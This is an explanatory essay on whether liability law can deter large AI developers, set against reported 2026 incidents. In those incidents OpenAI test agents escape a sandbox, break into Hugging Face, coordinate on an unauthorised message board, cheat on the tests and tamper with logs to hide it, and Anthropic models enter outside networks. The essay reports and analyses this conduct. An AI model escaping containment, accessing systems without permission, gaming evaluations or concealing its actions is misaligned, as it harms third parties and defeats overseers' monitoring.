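# Whether legal liability will reach large AI developers that cause harm

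## How liability is meant to deter a company

Legal liability is the duty under the law to answer for a harm by paying for it, being punished or stopping the conduct that caused it. It compensates the people harmed and gives companies a reason to prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for damage will spend some money beforehand to avoid it. Lawyers and economists call that effect deterrence, and governments have relied on it for generations with railways, drug makers, banks and oil companies. A newer question is whether it would work on large AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

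Whether liability will reach large AI developers became a practical question in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then said that its own models had hacked three outside organisations during testing (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which CNBC thought was the first public case of its kind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other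 Equitable Relief* that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

No court had ruled by early December on who pays for such a break-in. In a related case in June, a German court held Google liable for its AI-written search summaries, a ruling that Schneier (2026) discusses in *AI and Liability*. But a company publishes a false summary under its own name, and it is harder to assign liability for a break-in that nobody told the agent to carry out. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

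Much of American AI policy now depends on whether liability will reach developers that cause harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules, but legal experts doubt that existing law is enough (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). If the experts are right, the United States lacks both new rules and an adequate deterrent.

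### Four routes to a company

The law can reach a company through private damages, civil penalties, criminal prosecution and court orders. One incident can set off all four.

Private damages are the money a victim wins by suing. In most accident cases the victim must prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. For some activities and some defective products the law applies strict liability instead, and the company pays however careful it was. If the company knew of a danger and went ahead anyway, a jury may add punitive damages on top of compensation for the loss. Most of these cases settle. Anthropic paid authors and publishers $1.5 billion in what *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls the biggest copyright settlement in history. American copyright law helps plaintiffs, though, by letting owners of registered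 works claim a set range of damages per work without proving what they lost. A hospital whose records an AI agent had corrupted would have to prove its loss item by item.

Governments can also sue for civil penalties without having to show that any particular person lost money. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed on 1 June 2026, seeks up to $10,000 per violation, damages, and disgorgement (the surrender of gains made by unlawful conduct), according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Civil penalties like these depend on the number of violations, not the size of the harm. At $10,000 each, a court would have to find 200,000 violations to match a $2 billion harm. That would be easy if it counted each misled user as a violation, but close to impossible if it counted each misleading statement instead.

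Only the government can bring a criminal prosecution, and it must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Most crimes also require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or intent. On paper, American law is unusually hard on companies. Under the rule of respondeat superior, a company is liable for crimes its employees commit within their jobs and for its benefit. Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*, point out that the rule covers crimes by junior staff, crimes against the company's express orders, and crimes at companies with effective compliance programmes. In all of these cases, a human employee committed the crime, which is one reason some lawyers told Tucker that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden over autonomous hacks.

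The last route is an injunction, a court order that requires a company to do something or to stop. Unlike a fine, it does not leave the company free to decide that the harm is worth paying for. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court and faces further penalties. LASST seeks no damages, only an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. California is suing partly for public nuisance, a claim, usually brought by a government, that conduct unreasonably endangers the public and must be stopped or its harm repaired. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

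### How prosecutors and companies settle

Few criminal cases against large companies reach a verdict. Most end in a corporate resolution, a negotiated end to the case that takes one of four main forms. In a guilty plea, the company admits the crime in court, and a judge convicts and sentences it. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company keeps agreed terms for a set period. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), prosecutors promise by contract not to file charges as long as the company keeps the terms. A declination is a prosecutor's decision not to charge, sometimes on condition that the company hands over its gains from the misconduct.

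The form matters because a convicted company may lose licences or its right to federal contracts, and Arlen and Kahan note that this can ruin it. A DPA or an NPA lets prosecutors punish the company without that risk. In return the company usually pays a fine, cooperates with the investigation and accepts conditions on how it runs itself. It may have to rebuild its compliance programme, add particular people to its board or change a line of business. It may also have to pay for a monitor, an outside person or firm that checks that it carries out the promised reforms and reports to the government.

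Official statistics miss most criminal enforcement against publicly traded companies. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* covers 110 organisations that federal courts sentenced in fiscal year 2025, 92% of which had pleaded guilty. Two thirds had fewer than 50 employees, and only 7% were publicly traded. The Commission collects no data on deferred prosecution agreements or non-prosecution agreements, which prosecutors tend to offer to publicly traded companies.

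### The expected penalty

The standard account of how liability changes behaviour comes from economics. In a 1968 essay, *Crime and Punishment*, Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice in which the offender weighs the gain against the expected penalty, which is the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. In the 1980s Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the corresponding theory for accidents, where the expected penalty is the amount to be paid multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

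Take a safeguard that costs c and lowers the probability of some harm by d. Call the size of the harm H, the chance that a harm leads to payment p, and the payment D. Then:

- society gains from the safeguard if d × H is more than c;
- the company gains from it if d × p × D is more than c.

The two tests give the same result when p × D equals H, so the payment D has to be H / p, the harm divided by the chance of payment. If a company pays for only one harm in four, each payment must be four times the harm to make up for the three it doesn't pay for.

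Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on safeguards that cut the chance of a $2 billion harm from 10% to 2%. The expected harm falls from $200 million to $40 million. Society saves $160 million for $50 million spent, so the developer ought to buy the safeguards. Whether it does depends on how much of the $160 million the developer itself would save.

| Chance that a harm leads to payment | Payment when it comes | Expected saving to the company | Buys the safeguards? |
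|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion (all of the harm) | $160 million | Yes |
| 100% | $1 billion (half) | $80 million | Yes |
| 20% | $2 billion (all) | $32 million | No |
| 20% | $1 billion (half) | $16 million | No |
| 20% | $10 billion (harm divided by 20%) | $160 million | Yes |

The safeguards break even when the chance that the company pays, multiplied by the share of the harm it pays for, equals 50/160, or about 31%. If the company pays for the whole harm but only one time in five, the safeguards cost it more than they save. The threshold depends on the price of the safeguards. Measures that did the same job for $10 million would break even at about 6%, and measures that cost $100 million would need more than 62%. Weak enforcement can therefore still deter, but it first removes the incentive to take expensive precautions, which may be the ones that matter for a company testing systems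 that can break into other people's networks.

The example so far assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for harm whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the $50 million safeguards as reasonable care, buying them removes the whole expected payment, which is $200 million times the chance of paying and the share paid, and the break-even point drops to 25%. So negligence can deter a little more with the same enforcement, provided that a court can tell which safeguards a careful developer would have bought. Under strict liability a court doesn't have to make that judgement, and the rule also affects choices that negligence seldom does, such as whether to run a dangerous test at all. Members of Congress have proposed both types. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable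 for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, Stanciuc reports, and a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make them pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

American law has no general rule that awards the harm divided by p, the probability that the offender is caught. Punitive damages come closest, but juries award them for blameworthy conduct, whereas the formula's multiplier depends only on how often offenders escape. Under the formula, a company that did nothing outrageous but had a nine in ten chance of never being found out should pay ten times the harm, an award few judges would approve.

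### Where the model falls short

One objection is that the model leaves out some of what a company loses. Arlen and Kahan cite evidence that other sanctions and civil penalties are often much larger than the criminal fine. D should therefore include every loss, including lost contracts and customers. But a larger D does not raise p, so deterrence can still be weak when p is low.

Liability can also fail to deter because a company can lower its expected penalty by making payment less likely instead of making the harm less likely. Suppose the developer in the earlier example pays in full for half of its harms. Doing nothing costs it $100 million in expectation. With safeguards, it spends $50 million and still expects to pay $20 million, for a total of $70 million. If it instead spends $10 million on keeping thin records and fighting every subpoena, so that only one harm in five leads to payment,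 it expects to pay $40 million, for a total of $50 million. Concealment is then cheaper than safeguards. VandeHei and Allen expect something milder but similar, with company lawyers pressing to tone down public warnings about AI because each warning helps to prove that the company foresaw the danger. Federal prosecutors try to counter this incentive by going easier on companies that report their own crimes, cooperate and keep effective compliance programmes, but this works only if the leniency is worth more to the company than staying silent.

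Liability can also fail to deter because shareholders bear a fine, through the value of their shares, while managers choose the safeguards. Suppose an executive owns a thousandth of the developer's shares and the company always pays in full. If safeguards cost the company $50 million and reduce its expected losses by $160 million, shareholders as a whole gain $110 million, of which the executive's share is $110,000. If the safeguards also delay a release on which the executive's $1 million bonus depends, the executive does better without them. Raising the fine helps only slowly, since the executive bears a thousandth of each extra dollar.

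Arlen and Kahan call a version of this gap "policing agency costs". Managers gain personally from tolerating wrongdoing or from weak internal policing, so nobody can rely on them to police in the company's interest. They conclude that in such companies the duties must fall on specific people who expect to be held responsible for them, or authority over compliance must pass to outsiders such as independent directors or a monitor. They think prosecutors should generally leave a company's governance alone and rely on sanctions if managers promptly investigated and reported the crime, or if a controlling shareholder can keep managers in line. Florida's Attorney General is addressing the gap more directly by seeking to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

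Managers may also care less about distant losses. Even a payment that is certain and in full deters less if it comes ten years after the decision. At a discount rate of 15% a year, the $160 million saving is worth about $40 million when the developer has to choose, which is less than the safeguards cost. Interest on the judgment could offset this discounting for the company, but not for an executive who will have left by then.

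Finally, a company may owe more in damages than it can pay. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and Shavell showed that liability beyond a company's assets has no effect on how much care it takes. Weak enforcement makes the problem worse, because the damages needed to deter a company equal the harm divided by p, the probability that it will have to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses the test case of a frontier AI company that owes about $20 billion. If only one such harm in five led to payment, the damages needed for deterrence would be $100 billion.

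### What has to go right

A low p usually has several causes. One common cause is the cost of proving a case. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) attributes systematic underenforcement in the small market for AI legal advice to this cost. For liability to work against a large developer, several other conditions must also hold. Some law must treat what an AI system did as the company's act. Someone must discover the harm and bring a case, and the case must end in a resolution that binds the company. The penalty must be large enough to matter relative to the company's revenue. Because managers make the decisions, executives must have something of their own to lose. Reforms ordered by a judge or agreed with prosecutors must last after the monitor leaves, and the money must reach the victims.

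The probabilities of these conditions multiply. Suppose the law applies, the harm comes to light, someone sues and the case ends in payment, each with a probability of 80% given those before it. The developer then pays after about 41% of the harms it causes. If payment covers three quarters of the loss, the developer expects to pay for just under 31% of the harm, so it does not buy the $50 million safeguards.

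## Whether the law can treat an AI system's act as the company's

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of whether the law will treat an AI agent's act as its developer's. OpenAI's agents did things for which a human hacker could go to prison, and nobody at the company told them to.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a note on the case by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the test as a benchmark of hundreds of real software flaws, in which the agent had to build a working attack for each flaw. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test and relied on a sealed environment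 to keep the agents off the open internet.

The agents found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Much of the detail comes from a complaint that the non-profit LASST filed in September, which draws on OpenAI's own technical report. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the complaint. LASST alleges that on 10 and 11 July agents used leaked credentials to request access to private datasets, then obtained confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. In under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) puts the total at roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose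 agents were responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the main figures, which METR's president, Chris Painter, gave to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter said that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. LASST quotes passages of METR's report saying that some agents wrote in their reasoning that the conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and that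 none tried to alert a human.

OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, the same day as METR, and called the episode a "warning shot". TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* points out that METR and Redwood did not examine earlier incidents in training or the company's response. A prosecutor would want to know about both, because they bear on what OpenAI's staff knew and when.

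Other developers then checked their own records. The three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models had all happened since April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. The cause was different from OpenAI's. An outside vendor had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the Claude models did not have to break out of it, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Meta made a similar disclosure in August (Slabe 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*).

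### A charge under the federal hacking law

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its basic offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. To convict OpenAI, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company accessed Hugging Face's computers without authorisation and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

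The agents plainly got into the computers, but the company has to be the one that accessed them. Courts have long accepted that a person can access computers through software. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 even though the program needed no further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case, a federal court in Georgia held that a car owner had adequately alleged intent where Porsche's remote software update caused damage the company had not meant to cause. Cohen and colleagues cite both cases as support for a charge over AI agents. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche chose to send its update to customers' cars, whereas OpenAI's staff chose to send agents into a closed test.

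Lack of authorisation is the easiest part to prove, because Hugging Face had not agreed to any of this and a leaked password is not permission. It is harder to prove when customers hand over their own passwords, as they did to Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped in their Amazon accounts. Amazon sued, and a court found that it was likely to win on some of its claims because it had expressly withdrawn permission. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's note, points out that the judge applied the ordinary rules on computer access to an autonomous agent without asking whether a human had directed each visit. The court's injunction against Perplexity was on hold pending an appeal when the firm wrote in July.

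If the charge fails, it will be because prosecutors cannot prove knowledge. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson 2026) quotes the Justice Department's instructions to its prosecutors, which require proof that the defendant was "aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized" when it acted. A company knows what its people know, and nothing public shows that any employee knew, on 10 or 11 July, that OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face. The agents' reasoning contains something that looks like guilty knowledge, but an AI agent is not a legal person, so its reasoning counts as evidence of what happened and not as anyone's state of mind.

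Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, illustrated this gap for the senators. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the incident, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Ohm said autonomous systems create difficult questions for crimes that depend on human intent, and he urged Congress to consider strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The harm to Hugging Face would probably fall outside that rule, since nobody was hurt and a platform for sharing AI models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure.

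Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He was also unsure that an amendment would help, because hacking laws are meant to be technology-neutral. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. Kajunju argues that the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they were able to, but that after a second, third or fourth incident no company can say so, and the next break-in is at least a knowing one.

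How far Kajunju's argument reaches depends on when a company learned of each incident. OpenAI's first account dated the agents' escape to 9 July, two days before the breach. LASST's complaint, written after the August reports, alleges that agents reached the internet by 26 May and seized control of an internal software tool on 26 June. It alleges that OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If staff understood on 5 July what the agents had been doing, Kajunju's point would apply to the Hugging Face attack itself and not only to later incidents. An intrusion that nobody had yet noticed would not help a prosecutor. LASST also cites a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software, as Constantin reports, but that attack came to light only after July.

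A second difficulty is that knowing a risk differs from knowing a fact. Suppose a developer has learned that one test run in a hundred ends with an agent breaking into somebody's computers, and it starts 500 more runs. The chance of at least one more break-in is above 99%, so the developer is practically certain that one will occur, but it does not know which agent will do it, when, or to whose computer. A carmaker is equally certain that its cars will kill people next year, and prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing them. They might charge a company that had switched the safeguards off, but they would be asking a court to extend the legal meaning of knowledge, and courts tend to read criminal statutes narrowly.

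Prosecutors have two ways round this, and neither is easy. The first is willful blindness, which lets a court treat a defendant as knowing something that it took care not to find out. The Supreme Court set the standard in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011): the defendant must believe that the fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Running the test without safeguards made a break-in more likely, but it did not stop anyone at OpenAI from finding out about one. A company that kept no logs, or told its engineers not to read them, would come much closer to meeting the Supreme Court's standard.

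The second is recklessness. One CFAA provision applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". Cohen and colleagues argue that switching off safeguards on a model whose job is to exploit vulnerabilities, and leaving it any link to outside networks, makes a plausible case of recklessness. That seems right about the conduct, but in the text they quote, recklessness applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The court in Morris's case made the same distinction, requiring the government to prove that he meant to enter the computers but not that he meant to harm them. The provision would therefore help a prosecutor mainly if they could already prove intentional access.

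Alston & Bird sorts such cases by what the humans wanted. If a user tells an agent to hack, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty. If the user gives it a broad task and it hacks along the way, the outcome may depend on how foreseeable that was. If the agent does something its developer could not have anticipated, intent is very hard to prove, unless the developer had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls. The Hugging Face incident falls between the last two categories, because OpenAI asked for hacking, though only of the test targets, and had disabled safety controls.

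Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, but an executive order cannot change what a prosecutor has to prove.

### Why the usual rules need a human wrongdoer

The American rule of respondeat superior makes an employer criminally liable for an employee's crime. If no employee committed a crime, the rule does not make the company liable, however bad the result.

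Some courts have stretched the rule. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Under that approach, a prosecutor could combine one OpenAI engineer's knowledge that the safeguards were off with another's knowledge that agents had already reached the internet. Other courts have been wary of the idea. It also covers only what some human knew, so if nobody knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face, a prosecutor couldn't use it to attribute that knowledge to the company.

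English law starts from a narrower rule. For most of the last century, a company committed a crime requiring intent only if the guilty person was its "directing mind and will", which in practice meant somebody at or near board level. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, charged Barclays, but a court threw out the charges in 2018 because the executives involved did not meet that standard. Parliament has since widened the rule to cover senior managers acting within their authority. An engineer who runs a test is unlikely to count as a senior manager, and Slabe notes that an AI agent is not even an employee.

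The British hacking statute, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, raises the same problem as the CFAA. Its basic offence requires intent to secure unauthorised access, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that anyone at OpenAI had that intent. The firm sees a possible gap in the law and raises the question of whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real harm to other people's computers.

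### California's answer in civil law

Civil claims often do not require a guilty mind, so an AI developer's most natural defence is to say that the AI did it. California has barred that defence since 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

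The section removes a defence but does not create a claim, so a plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defective product or a breach of some other law. A developer may not argue that its agent acted alone, but it can still contest causation and foreseeability, for example by arguing that no reasonable developer would have expected what the agent did. That argument gets weaker with each incident. Kajunju's point about repetition is stronger in civil law than in criminal law because a negligence case requires only a foreseeable risk.

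LASST's suit is an early test. The group sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that OpenAI had "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused others to access them, in breach of California's hacking law. That law gives the right to sue to the computer's owner, and Hugging Face has not sued. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which someone who has lost money or property through an unlawful or unfair business practice can ask for an injunction. LASST cites section 1714.46 to block the defense that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. It argues that OpenAI is responsible because it "is both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm".

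The argument has some weaknesses. The hacking law requires a defendant to act knowingly, and a rule against blaming the AI does not show that any person knew. Section 1714.46 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST's own loss is dozens of hours of staff time spent briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. That may be enough to let it sue, since in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a medical association's diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in a case against the insurer Aetna. It is a separate question whether the legislature had this kind of harm in mind in section 1714.46. The California Attorney General, who sued in November, can largely avoid that question by suing on behalf of the public.

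LASST may be able to avoid the problem of proving knowledge, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unfair practices as well as unlawful ones. Lotz reports LASST's argument that OpenAI's "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" is unfair in itself. A judge who agreed could order changes without deciding whether anybody at OpenAI knowingly hacked anything. LASST wants one injunction that would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers, but OpenAI might not breach it if an agent escaped without anyone's knowledge. LASST's broader request, for a ban on unfair practices that threaten serious public harm, could cover the decision to run such a test without safeguards.

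OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told WIRED that the Hugging Face incident was serious, that OpenAI had since taken a series of actions, and that the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

### Treating the AI as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes revising respondeat superior. He considers the premise that a company can act only through human beings obsolete. When a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, he argues, the law should treat the system's conduct as the company's, much as it does an employee's. The advantage of this approach is that a court or legislature would need to change only one rule for the rest of corporate criminal law to apply to AI.

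Diamantis would let courts infer a company's guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who worked on workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, thinks such a pattern may be hard to prove, and cites METR's account of how complex and costly such investigations are. After a first incident, there may be no pattern. Slabe also objects that respondeat superior ignores precautions, so a developer with excellent safeguards is as guilty as one with none. Prosecutors would still have to show that an AI's behaviour meets the elements of a crime that legislators wrote for people.

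The Hugging Face case is also hard to fit to Diamantis's two conditions, control and benefit. OpenAI would say that it did not control agents that had escaped its environment and were tampering with its logs, and that it did not benefit from agents that spoiled the results of its own test by cheating. The control argument is the weaker of the two, because companies already answer for employees who disobey orders, and control can mean the power to design, instruct and switch off a system. On benefit, American courts generally require that the employee meant, at least in part, to serve the employer, and a company usually isn't guilty of an employee's fraud against it. A prosecutor could answer that OpenAI benefits from running hacking evaluations and that the break-in was a product of that activity. The outcome would depend on how broadly the courts defined benefit.

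### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe would create a new crime rather than change the rules of attribution. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. It would not have to prove that the AI knew or intended anything. Deployment would include internal use, so the crime would cover unreleased models. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm.

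Slabe's model is the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A large organisation is guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable prevention procedures. Slabe favours putting this burden of proof on the company because it holds the evidence about its own safeguards. He finds American precedents in the rule that lets courts convict executives of some offences they did not know about, and in the crime of willfully failing to keep an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which lay behind TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024.

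The question that defeats a CFAA charge would not arise under this offence. A trial over Hugging Face would examine whether a sealed environment was a reasonable precaution for agents with their safeguards off, and whether it was reasonable to restart the tests on 7 July. Anthropic's three cases would end differently, or at least involve different evidence, because the lapse there was a vendor's open connection. The jury would have to consider how closely a careful developer checks its vendors. But the threshold might keep both companies out of court. Slabe gives no figure for it, and he accepts that the damage in these incidents was contained. A threshold high enough to exclude minor mishaps could also exclude the near misses that led him to propose the offence.

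Slabe considers dropping the defence and convicting any company whose AI causes serious harm, but he rejects strict liability for serious crimes. He accepts it in tort, the branch of law that compensates for injuries, where the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed it for frontier AI, and he would accept it for regulatory breaches such as a missed reporting deadline. The Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. A conviction is also supposed to condemn, and Slabe thinks that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation. He also argues that activities under strict liability, such as moving nuclear waste, usually have a narrow use, so deterring some of them does society little harm, whereas AI has many uses and a rule that convicts careful developers would discourage some good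 ones. He adds that such a law would be hard to pass.

The defence is difficult to apply because a court must decide what counts as reasonable when nobody knows how to do the job well. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the same Senate hearing that researchers have no reliable technical way to monitor models whose reasoning humans cannot read. If a court judged developers against the best methods available, a developer could follow them all, cause a disaster and be acquitted. The court could instead hold that a reasonable developer without a working method would not run the test. Slabe's wording allows either reading, and the offence would be much stricter under the second.

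### What Britain's offences have produced

Britain has had an offence of this kind since July 2011, long enough to show how it works in practice. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

Prosecutors have used the offence against large companies that they probably could not have reached under the old attribution rule. Between 2015 and 2023, at least ten companies entered deferred prosecution agreements that included a count of failing to prevent bribery. Rolls-Royce agreed in 2017 to pay £497 million, and Airbus agreed in 2020 to pay about €991 million as the British share of a settlement with three countries. At least four more companies were convicted: the construction consultancy Sweett Group, the oil services company Petrofac, a British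 subsidiary of the commodity trader Glencore, and the small refurbishment company Skansen Interiors. Prosecutors in these cases did not have to prove that a director knew about the bribes.

Of those four, only Skansen fought the charge before a jury. It had about 30 employees, its former managing director had paid bribes to win contracts, and the new management had reported the matter to the police. The company argued that its ordinary financial controls were adequate procedures for a business of its size. The jury convicted it in 2018. By then Skansen was dormant and had no assets, and the judge imposed no penalty.

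Rolls-Royce and Airbus never argued to a jury that their procedures were adequate. They accepted that they had failed, negotiated terms and paid, so neither case became the "trial of the safeguards, with evidence, in public" that Slabe hopes a prosecution would be. An English DPA does need a judge's approval and comes with a published statement of facts. But more than a decade of enforcement has produced very little case law on what adequate procedures are, and companies rely mainly on government guidance. Large AI developers would have the same reasons to settle. They would also have less guidance, since people understand much better how to stop a sales agent paying bribes than how to contain a model that can hack.

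Britain has also tried only half of Slabe's proposal. For each existing offence, prosecutors must first prove that a person associated with the company committed a crime, such as bribery or fraud. Under the law, an AI system cannot commit a crime, so none of these offences would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Britain has not tried the part that Slabe adds, in which harm caused by a machine replaces the human crime.

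Britain's cases have also been slow. The bribery offence produced its first results, Standard Bank's deferred prosecution agreement and Sweett's guilty plea, at the end of 2015, more than four years after it took effect. A parallel offence of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion took effect in September 2017, but the tax authority brought its first charge only in 2025, against an accountancy firm in Stockport. The fraud offence on which Slabe models his own took effect on 1 September 2025 and applies only to conduct after that date. At the pace of the bribery offence, its first result would come around the end of 2029. If a legislature passed an AI version in 2027, the same delay would put the first result in 2031.

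## Who discovers the harm and who brings the case

Even a law that fully covers an AI agent's conduct won't deter developers if the harm stays hidden, because an incident that no one notices or can trace to a developer adds nothing to that developer's expected penalty, however large the fine. With AI agents, noticing the harm and tracing it are separate tasks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the break-in, but it took OpenAI to trace it.

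### How the AI incidents came to light

Hugging Face caught the intruder and shut it out on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a July report from KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California Attorney General cites that claim as evidence of "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's monitoring. The claim also means that if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might have missed it too.

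Other victims noticed less, including two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Most of what the public knows about these incidents therefore comes from the developers. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Meta followed in August. The other developers' models may have behaved better, or the developers may have tested less, looked less hard, or kept quiet about what they found, and outsiders cannot tell which.

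Much corporate wrongdoing in other industries also stays hidden. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that only about one corporate fraud in three comes to light. The estimate is based on what happened after the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. Earlier work by the same economists on frauds at large American companies found that employees exposed 17% of the known cases, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator in charge, exposed only 7%.

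Outsiders can sometimes discover what people inside a company don't disclose. Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions came out because researchers at West Virginia University drove its cars on ordinary roads in 2013 with measuring equipment on board. Anyone can get hold of a Volkswagen, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with an unreleased model in a test environment. METR saw the records of the July attack because OpenAI let it. Employees are therefore the most likely independent source of information, and the California complaint already quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI staff about losing control of AI.

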